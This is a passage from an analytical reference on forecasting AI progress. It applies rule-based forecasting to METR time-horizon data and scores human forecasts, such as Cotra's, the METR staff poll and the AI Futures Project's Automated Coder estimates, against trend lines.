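Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything from the roughly 100-page report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also points out that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the doubling is a return to normal.

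Naam offers a rival explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that much of the gain in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the frontier. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company's spending on data and experiments can grow faster while its training compute grows at the same rate as before.

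The catching-up argument is the most important one for forecasting the best model from any company, because a company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before without the frontier speeding up. OpenAI's result was much milder. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the same index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points for the whole frontier.

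The trend line puts Epoch AI's index at about 170 at the end of the year. If the frontier had doubled its pace in June, the index would be at about 178 by then, above the forecast's interval, so the year-end value offers a test of whether it did. The September record showed no sign of a doubling, but it covers only released models, and the argument also involves Anthropic's unreleased ones.

The index also provides a rough check on METR's doubling times. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is the rate METR found from 2023 on. OpenAI's rise of 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule of thumb comes from the same models that METR tested.

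### Growth at 50% and at 80%

Naam mainly argues that the benchmark trend overstates progress on real work. The length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. Yet OpenAI reports fast gains. Its agents went from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours between March and October, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours.

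Both can be true. Putting OpenAI's figures into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives this:

| | Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.46 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The agents gained most on the longest tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and moves the 80% point back toward shorter tasks. The last column is a rough guide at best, because there are only two success rates for each date and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest task in the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they give the agents as the agents improved.

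On METR's own tasks, the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons has not widened. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons are about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, a factor of four, down slightly from a factor of five in 2025. Forecasters should still state which success rate they are using, because the two horizons can have different doubling times.

### When faster growth feeds on itself

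The dispute over what caused the speedup matters because different causes imply different future growth. If Anthropic sped up by spending more, growth should settle at the new rate, or fall back when spending levels off. If the models themselves are causing the speedup, each better model brings the next one sooner and the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop this in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and METR is not confident in it.

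A forecast of continuing acceleration is as sensitive to small changes in its assumptions as an S-curve forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time, it becomes infinite after 80 months. To tell these cases apart at the fourth doubling, an analyst would have to distinguish a doubling time of 2.9 months from one of 3.4. Lee pointed out in April that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to show whether there had been any recent acceleration.

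### Which rate should a forecaster use?

The table shows how accurate each rate would have been since 2023, using three record-setting models as starting points to forecast the task length of a later one. The long rate is a doubling every seven months. The recent rate is the growth rate since the previous model in the series, which was a doubling every 27 months at the first starting point, every 2.6 months at the second and every 3.7 months at the third. Errors are in doublings, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

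| Origin and last record | Outcome | No change | Long rate | Recent rate | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, GPT-4o, 5 minutes | 60 minutes in February 2025 | −3.6 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 5.3 hours in November 2025 | −2.4 | −1.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | about 16 hours, some five months after that model | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
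| Average size of error | | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In May 2024, extrapolating the recent rate gave the worst forecast apart from assuming no change. The record had barely moved since GPT-4, and continuing that slow growth gave a horizon of about six minutes by February 2025. Nine months later, the same rule gave too high a forecast because it continued a burst of growth that had come partly from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. By the start of 2026, it was the best choice. Mixing the two rates did best on average, mostly because their errors in the second row happened to cancel out.

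These figures are a reconstruction. METR first published horizons in March 2025, and the figures come from tasks it introduced in 2026. GPT-4o's interval runs from 3 to 10 minutes, so the first row could be off by a doubling. The change looked less dramatic at the time to ryan_greenblatt (2025), who, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He judged that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

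A workable rule could read:

1. Measure the recent rate on one version of the tasks, using only horizons above half an hour.
2. Keep the long rate alone until growth has differed from it for at least a year and a second measure, such as Epoch AI's index, shows the same change.
3. After that, give the recent rate a weight of *n*/(*n* + *h*), where *n* is the number of years the new pace has lasted and *h* is the lead time in years. Average the numbers of doublings, not the hours.
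4. Do not project a pace faster than the recent one unless the frontier has sped up, and not just one company.

The weight in step 3 again comes from Lindy's law. A pace that has lasted three years gets 75% of the weight in a forecast one year ahead and 50% in a forecast three years ahead.

Steps 2 and 3 would have missed by 2.2, 1.1 and 0.4 doublings at the three forecast origins, or 1.2 on average. That is a little better than using either rate alone and a little worse than an equal mix of the two, but three outcomes are too few for these differences to mean much. The lull of 2023 and 2024 supports waiting, because following the latest growth then would have led to large errors. However, waiting also delays the response to real changes, as in February 2025.

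As of December 2026, the faster pace has lasted about three years, and the index supports it. With a recent doubling time of four months, the rule gives 6.4-fold growth over the next year, compared with 3.3-fold at the long-term rate and 8-fold at the recent rate. Over three years, it gives 134-fold growth, compared with 35-fold at the long-term rate and 512-fold at the recent rate.

Forecasters need a starting value for these multipliers, and METR's 50% horizons from before the November update are unreliable above 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that horizons at 80% success are still well below the longest the same tasks can measure. A forecaster could start from Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour 80% horizon, provided they state the success level and measure the outcome at 80% as well.

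## What do the economic rules predict when applied to an AI series?

Rule-based forecasting (RBF) makes forecasts from annual sales records, and an analyst can apply the same arithmetic to METR's time horizons. The forecasts in this section are this reference's own calculation, not a published application of RBF. They cover the three years from the end of January 2026, when METR's longest published horizon was 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest version, the horizon grows between 8-fold and 34-fold, depending on how the analyst answers two yes-or-no questions about the series. The growth rate the analyst starts with affects the forecast more than those answers do.

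### Coding the horizons

The 1992 rules are for annual data, so the table uses the longest horizon at the end of each year. The figures up to 2024 are the ones Lee lists, and the last comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| End of year | Model with the longest horizon | Horizon | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 3.9 in three years |
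| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 3.3 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 3.0 |

Most of the features are easy to code. The causal force is growth, because developers keep adding compute and improving their algorithms, and nobody is working to reduce performance on long tasks. Armstrong and colleagues tell analysts to name a force only when it is obvious, and growth is obvious here. The growth is multiplicative, so rule 2 switches the calculation to logarithms. The long-run and recent trends are both upward. None of these codes adds damping.

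The calculation assumes an R² of 0.95, slightly below the figure for METR's original exponential, because METR reports a slightly lower value for the revised data. The exact value has little effect, because rule 92 converts it into a damping of (1 − 0.95)/6, or 0.8%.

METR's change of task suite counts as a jump in level because the definition of that feature includes changes in how the data are measured. The rules for a jump put more weight on the latest value, which makes sense if the whole series has shifted up or down by the same amount. But METR's revision changed the slope of the trend, and no rule corrects for that.

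Two other features, an unstable recent trend and a suspicious pattern, are open to dispute. The case for coding them is that METR's doubling times get shorter the later the trend line starts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also gives a reason to distrust the latest pace, arguing that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

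But whether this history looks stable depends on how often the analyst samples it. The year-end records rose steadily in the last three years, by 3.0, 3.3 and 3.0 doublings, so an analyst who saw only annual data would probably code neither feature. The irregularity appears at shorter intervals. The record barely moved for more than a year after GPT-4, then rose about eightfold between May and December 2024.

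The series more clearly shows a third feature, a changing basic trend. Growth averaged 1.3 doublings a year up to 2022 and about 3 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also finds an acceleration, but places it in 2024, a year later than it appears in the year-end horizons.

### Damping over three years

The simplest version uses only RBF's long-range model and gives regression, Holt's method and Brown's method the same trend, a doubling every seven months. That is 1.71 doublings a year. If the analyst codes both disputed features, the damping factor is 0.8% for scatter, 5% for the suspicious pattern and 10% for the unstable trend, or 15.8% in total. Rule 95 then keeps 84% of the trend in the second year and 71% in the third:

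1.71 + 1.44 + 1.21 = 4.4 doublings

The horizon grows 21-fold, compared with 5.1 doublings, or 35-fold, without damping.

The same two codes also shift 30% of the trend's weight to a forecast of no change. The unstable trend accounts for 20 points and the suspicious pattern for 10. With 70% of the trend left, the forecast drops to 3.1 doublings, or an 8-fold increase.

| Disputed features the analyst codes | Damping factor | Growth, damping only | Growth, damping and no-change weight | Horizon in January 2029 |
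|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8% | 34-fold | 34-fold | 183 hours |
| Suspicious pattern | 5.8% | 29-fold | 21-fold | 110 hours |
| Unstable recent trend | 10.8% | 24-fold | 13-fold | 69 hours |
| Both | 15.8% | 21-fold | 8-fold | 44 hours |

The top row equals more than a month of full-time human work, and the bottom row equals just over a week. The same damping would barely change the forecast for an economic series. If sales grow at 5% a year, a factor of 15.8% lowers a three-year forecast by about 2%, but it lowers the AI forecast by 41%, even before the no-change weight is applied.

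These figures assume that rule 95 shrinks only each later year's growth. If it instead shrinks all the growth since the forecast origin, coding both features gives 3.6 doublings rather than 4.4, before applying the no-change weight.

Coding the causal forces as unknown would lower the forecast more if the analyst also used the 40% damping that Adya and colleagues later recommended for annual series of that kind. Damping alone would then limit three-year growth to about 10-fold, even if the analyst coded neither disputed feature.

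### A wrong growth rate costs more

If the horizon doubles every four months until January 2029, it will grow by 9 doublings, or 512-fold, and the most cautious forecast will be 5.9 doublings too low. Damping accounts for 0.8 doublings of that shortfall and the no-change weight for 1.3. The other 3.9 come from starting with a seven-month doubling time.

Even rounding METR's long-run doubling time from 196 days to seven months lowers predicted three-year growth from 48-fold to 35-fold. The difference is 0.4 of a doubling, more than half the effect of damping. METR's 95% interval for the original long-run estimate, 162 to 223 days, implies three-year growth of between 30-fold and 109-fold.

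The analyst's first decision, whether to delete early data as irrelevant under rule 1, may therefore affect the forecast most. Deleting the three models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time to 131 days and gives undamped growth of about 330-fold over three years. This adds 3.2 doublings to the forecast, roughly four times as many as damping removes.

There is a reasonable case for deleting the early values, because METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. But deleting them would leave only three annual values, far fewer than the rules were designed for. Armstrong and colleagues say they do not know how their procedure performs on short series.

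### Adding the recent trend

A fuller calculation is fairer to RBF, which would not have used the seven-month rate throughout. On the year-end records, Holt's and Brown's methods would give a trend of about three doublings a year. Rule 97 also gives the long-range model only a third of the weight in a forecast three years ahead, and the rest goes to the short-range model, which has no damping.

With neither disputed feature coded, the short-range model gives 20% of the weight to the regression trend and 80% to the two smoothing methods:

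0.20 × 1.71 + 0.80 × 3 = 2.74 doublings a year

The long-range model moves 15 points to regression, so its trend starts at 2.55. The table shows both codings, in doublings unless stated otherwise.

| | Neither disputed feature | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range trend, per year | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Long-range trend, first year | 2.55 | 1.69 |
| Short-range growth over three years | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Long-range growth over three years, damped | 7.6 | 4.3 |
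| Blended forecast | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Blended forecast as a multiple | 259-fold | 37-fold |

With both features coded, the forecast is almost the same as extending the seven-month trend with no damping. The cautious codes happen to lower the forecast about as much as the faster recent growth raises it. The result may be sensible, but it is a coincidence, since no rule is designed to produce the long-run rate.

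The gap between the columns is more worrying. Two analysts who agree on all the data and every rule can produce forecasts that differ sevenfold because one of them finds the recent pattern odd. Coding a changing basic trend matters much less. It changes the blended forecast by less than a tenth, because it takes weight from the slow regression trend as well as giving more to the no-change forecast.

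This version still omits the rules for estimating the current level, because it starts every method from the latest record. It also uses assumed trends for Holt's and Brown's methods instead of fitting their smoothing constants.

### One forecast, scored

None of the three-year forecasts can be scored before 2029, but a shorter one can be scored now. In December 2024, o1 had the longest horizon, at 40 minutes. At the seven-month doubling rate, the forecast for fourteen months later, in February 2026, is 2.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month.

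| Forecast for February 2026 | Hours | Error in doublings | Error relative to no change, in doublings | Error relative to no change, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplest RBF version, both disputed features | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 7.5 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The seven-month rule removes about half of the no-change forecast's error when measured in doublings, but only 18% when measured in hours. The measure in hours is misleading here because, when the outcome is 12 hours, any forecast of an hour or two misses by roughly 10 or 11 hours. Correctly forecasting that the horizon will grow, even that it will quadruple, therefore reduces the error only a little.

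Over 14 months, damping lowers the RBF forecast by only a twentieth of a doubling. The rest of the loss in accuracy comes from the weight on the no-change forecast.

The outcome is uncertain. At the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the seven-month rule missed by 1.0 doubling and the no-change forecast by 3.0. At the upper end, 66 hours, they missed by 4.6 and 6.6 respectively. The rule was therefore better than the no-change forecast across the whole interval, but the size of its error is highly uncertain. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours for the model to about eight or 20. Those figures are 1.3 doublings apart, which is more than damping subtracts from the forecast over three years. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally either.

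This test also favors the seven-month rule because METR published that rate three months after the forecast origin, so nobody could have applied it in December 2024. The choice of endpoint matters less. Stopping at GPT-5 in August 2025, with a horizon of about three hours, gives a relative error of 0.47 in doublings instead of 0.52. But the two tests share an origin and most of the same growth, so they amount to little more than one case, which is weak evidence about a rule.

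The January 2026 forecasts can also be partly checked already. The most cautious one, 8-fold growth in three years, includes 1.2 doublings in the first year, which puts the horizon at about 12 hours in January 2027. According to METR's update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026, and corrected a curve-fitting mistake on March 3. Its central estimate of the horizon was then about 12 hours, so the level forecast for January 2027 had been reached within about five weeks.

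### Which rules carry over

The switch to logarithms is essential for a series like this one. Coding the causal forces is also worth keeping, because it makes the analyst state why growth should continue and lets the system extend a steady trend nearly in full. The rules for contrary series do not apply while horizons are rising and the causal forces are coded as growth.

The damping percentages and the no-change weights need recalibrating. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that new kinds of data would require new rules and refinements to the old ones. But even 126 series were too few to calibrate many of the original rules, and an analyst with a handful of overlapping AI series has far less data. Until there are more series, the technology cost records, on which undamped trends did well, are a better guide than economic data. An analyst who finds the recent pattern suspicious could widen the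 forecast's interval without moving its center.

Rule 4, which averages an unusual last observation with the forecast made a year earlier, needs particular care. Suppose an analyst had applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was put at 12 hours in February. A year earlier, the longest horizon was 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the seven-month doubling trend from there gives 3.3 hours. Averaging 3.3 and 12 on a logarithmic scale gives a starting point of 6.3 hours. This lowers the forecast by 0.9 of a doubling, more than three years of damping would. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in May, so treating the February figure as a fluke would probably have been a mistake.

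A few rules have no clear meaning for this series. One puts more weight on the recent trend after six consecutive moves in the same direction. Such a run is informative for a company's annual sales, which could have fallen in any of those years, but the longest horizon to date cannot fall unless METR revises its measurements.

The six-year blending period is the hardest to adapt to AI. Armstrong and colleagues chose it because they assumed that causal forces would significantly affect most series within six years. METR's entire record is about that long. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon doubles ten times in six years, growth that would take an economy expanding at 3% a year about 240 years. A shorter period seems right, but the AI data provide no basis for choosing its length. With a two-year period, the three-year forecast comes entirely from the long-range model, and with both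 disputed features coded, growth drops from 37-fold to 19-fold.

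## Do human forecasters improve on the trend line?

Rule-based forecasting leaves the analyst a few yes-or-no judgments, whereas most published forecasts about AI rely entirely on judgment. Some of those forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The forecasters usually did better than a prediction of no change, but they beat a trend line less reliably. Their largest errors were underestimates.

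### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters compete for prize money. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June 2022. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

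| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters made their prediction, and they expected it to almost double in a year. It rose more than sevenfold, to about the level they had predicted for 2025. Their error of 38 points was only slightly smaller than the 43 points of a no-change forecast. A trend rule could not have done better, because MATH had come out five months before the forecast and had no trend to extrapolate.

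The forecasters expected moderate gains on all four tests. They greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated progress in robustness to altered images, where the record barely improved and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on the risks in question and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier, mostly geopolitical questions. Four of the AI questions have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

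| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score in 2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best QuALITY score in 2024 (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every question, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. By then, a crude forecast for MATH could be made by fitting a logistic curve through the scores of 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022. That curve reaches 90% in July 2023. The best scores passed 90% in 2024, so the curve was up to a year early, which is a fair-sized error. Two points are a poor basis for any curve, but someone who trusted this one would have been less surprised than either group.

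The forecasts for 2025 were better. Around the start of that year, more than 400 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a little too high, like the logistic forecast by Pimpale and colleagues. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate, as the leading AI companies' combined revenue was nearly twice the median. AI Digest's 2026 survey can't be scored until the year ends.

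The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts since 2025. Most of the questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few of the forecasts can be scored yet. The panel will eventually show whether the same people get better with feedback.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 is a cleaner test, because she published both the trend and how far her forecast departed from it. Her January median was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. That median is about 0.4 doublings above the 18 hours implied by the trend of doubling every seven months.

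Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early February, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Going from the January record of five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and the new model had covered 1.3 of them. Cotra also considered its results on the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would have taken people weeks or months. In March she no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

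In March, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Starting from 12 hours in early February, it would reach 35 hours by then if it doubled every seven months, as in the long-run trend, and 78 hours if it doubled every four months. Reaching 100 hours would take a doubling every three and a half months. Her January forecast was 0.4 doublings above the long-run trend, and her March forecast was 1.5 doublings above it.

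Cotra based her reasoning partly on how well long tasks can be divided, which a trend line ignores. Several people can split up a month-long project fairly well, but they can't usefully split an hour of debugging. An agent that consistently managed 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

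The year-end figure is hard to establish. METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May was already above her 20th percentile, and METR considered longer estimates from that suite unreliable. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. By mid-year it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The capability index provides an indirect estimate. According to Naam, converting index scores to horizons at 80% success gives 33 times the 16 minutes that OpenAI's agents manage on the company's own research tasks, or about nine hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 50% horizon would be about 35 hours.

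| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Error in doublings if the truth is 35 hours | Error if it is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Cotra, January | 24 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Average of the 7-month and 4-month rates | 29 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 48 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Cotra, March | over 100 | at least +1.5 | about right |

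Under both assumptions, Cotra's January adjustment went in the right direction but was too small. Her judgment improved on the long trend, but a mechanical average of the long and recent rates would have been more accurate. Whether the March revision was also an improvement depends on which column is closer to the truth. Naam mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The March guess was much too high if Todd means at 50% success, but it was good if he means at 80%, since the 50% horizon would then be around 120 to 160 hours.

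METR staff made a similar forecast a little earlier. In late 2025, the record time horizon was 2.7 hours, held by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In an informal poll, a dozen staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. These answers imply a central estimate of a bit over 20 hours. Doubling every seven months from 2.7 hours would give about 10 hours by then, and doubling every four months would give about 28. One reader objected that the staff forecast was far above trend, but within three months Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 10 hours, the level that the seven-month trend gives for the end of 2026. The staff also saw about a 40% chance that the question would end without a clear answer, which now looks perceptive too.

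This is one of the better cases for human judgment, because people who knew the data well correctly distrusted the long trend before METR had published its faster estimates. However, the sample was only ten or twelve colleagues, and they knew more about the tests than outsiders did.

### Delphi, averaging and base rates

Several methods try to keep what a person knows while removing some of the noise from the number they write down.

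The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, collects forecasts in rounds. Each expert gives an estimate and reasons without knowing who else is on the panel. An organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and after two or three rounds the organizer takes the median. Anonymity keeps a senior or talkative expert from deciding the group's answer. But people with unusual answers tend to move toward the middle, and on the MATH benchmark in 2021 an unusually high answer would have been the best one.

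A simpler option is to average forecasts that people have made independently. For a quantity that grows by multiples, the average should be of the forecasts' logarithms, which measure doublings. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 80 hours have an ordinary mean of about 37 hours, which depends mostly on the highest one. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to hours gives about 25.

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters do not share. Suppose each forecaster's typical error is *s* doublings and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*. The typical error of an average of *n* forecasts is then:

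*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If each person's forecast is typically off by one doubling and the errors are unrelated, the average of ten forecasts is off by about 0.3 doublings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten is off by 0.8 doublings, and the average of a hundred by almost as much. AI forecasters tend to look at the same METR chart and read one another's posts, so the second case is probably more realistic. The average forecast from a survey of 400 people can therefore be almost as far off as one person's forecast.

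A third method is to start from a base rate, the frequency or average outcome in similar past cases, and then adjust for what is special about the present one. For Cotra's question, an obvious set of cases is the growth of the longest horizon in each of the three preceding years, which averaged 3.1 doublings. Starting from five hours, that much growth gives 43 hours, which is above her 80th percentile. She could not have made this exact calculation, because METR released the revised figures it uses two weeks after her forecast. Still, it shows how much the choice of cases matters, since 24 hours was a high forecast compared with the record since 2019 but a low one compared with the last three years.

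### A model with judged inputs

The remaining method is to break the question into parts, estimate what you can from data, and use judgment for the rest. Biological Anchors was an early example. The most closely watched current example comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

The AI Futures Model starts from the METR trend. The forecaster estimates the time horizon an AI would need to do all of a company's programming, then extrapolates the trend to find when AI will reach it. This milestone, called the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model then adjusts the date for three things that could change the trend: slower growth in compute and other inputs, AI's own contribution to research, and the possibility that each doubling of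 the horizon is easier than the last.

Later stages depend on research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. The model has parameters for how fast AI improves at this and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It runs many simulations with different values for these parameters to produce a range of dates.

Data support only some of these values. Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so the horizon it would need is a guess. The growth of research taste and how much shorter later doublings get are also guesses. The project describes many such inputs as intuitive guesses and lets visitors to its website change them.

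A simplified version shows how much two of these guesses matter. The table starts from a five-hour horizon and gives the months until the horizon reaches the required length.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 35 | 20 | 17 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 61 | 35 | 24 |
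| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 84 | 48 | 29 |

If the doubling time stays at seven months, raising the requirement from one month of work to ten years adds four years to the forecast, but it adds only one year if doublings keep getting shorter. The effect of each guess depends on the others, so a critic who wants to challenge the date has to know all of them.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output. At the end of 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder with the inputs preferred by Eli Lifland, one of its developers. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had also moved the previous version's date later, and at the end of 2025 he thought the later date had turned out better.

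The project's dates then moved like this:

- **End of 2025.** The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. By the project's own account, most of the shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence.
- **February 2026.** The *AI 2027* team graded its scenario and found that progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).
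- **Spring.** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One of the reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was the switch to METR's revised tasks, which show faster growth.
- **Later in the year.** The dates became slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also reported better evidence and modeling.
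- **November.** After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can do all AI research without people, moved from about 2030 to 2027, as *Quickly, There’s No Time* relates. All the project's forecasters expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

The November milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder because it includes research taste as well as programming. If Lifland now expects it in 2027, he must also expect full automation of coding by then. At the end of 2025, he gave that only about a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027. His caution about the model added a year and a half to his forecast and now seems to have made it worse, though this judgment rests on a later forecast because the outcome is not yet known.

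Swings this large within a year are uncomfortable for anyone planning around the dates, but they are easier to learn from than a revised hunch because readers can see what caused them. The change at the end of 2025 came from the structure of the model, part of the spring change came from METR's new tasks, and the biggest single influence in November was one report. Someone who distrusts that report can discount the last change and keep the others.

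### Why so many forecasts were too low

The most common explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a familiar number and adjust too little. It fits the MATH forecast, where 6.9% was the only number available, and Cotra's January forecast, which stayed within half a doubling of the long trend. It doesn't fit the 70.4% forecast for altered images, where forecasters moved too far from the last value.

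Many people also expected growth to stay at its old pace or flatten. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Others doubted that AI would speed up AI research so soon. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI to advance quickly, had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one in the data.

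These defaults are reasonable. Armstrong, Green and Graefe would have recommended something similar, and in most economic series a burst of growth fades. Forecasters who applied these defaults to AI were drawing on data where they work.

Such habits are hard to unlearn because the big questions take decades to resolve, so forecasters get little feedback. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that in a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Different framings of a single definition moved estimates by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

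Forecast revisions are informative even before the outcome is known. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account should be as likely to revise in one direction as in the other. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved toward earlier dates. When revisions keep going the same way, forecasters were probably too slow to account for the evidence. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since it moved its dates back by years before bringing them forward again.

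The original *AI 2027* scenario also provides the best-documented cases of overestimating progress. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley pointed out that month, in a reply to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, that the record was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. The forecast was 10 points too high, barely more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been about 11 points too low.

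A second commenter in the same discussion took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in about April 2026, roughly four months later than the curve showed, though on METR's revised tasks. The forecast was therefore much closer than it seemed in August 2025.

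Lifland now calculates that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research and finds the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too high. Both can be right, because Lifland's comparison concerns the pace of improvement on well-specified tests and Naam's concerns the length of messy real tasks. Whether a forecaster was too optimistic depends on which of these the forecast was about.

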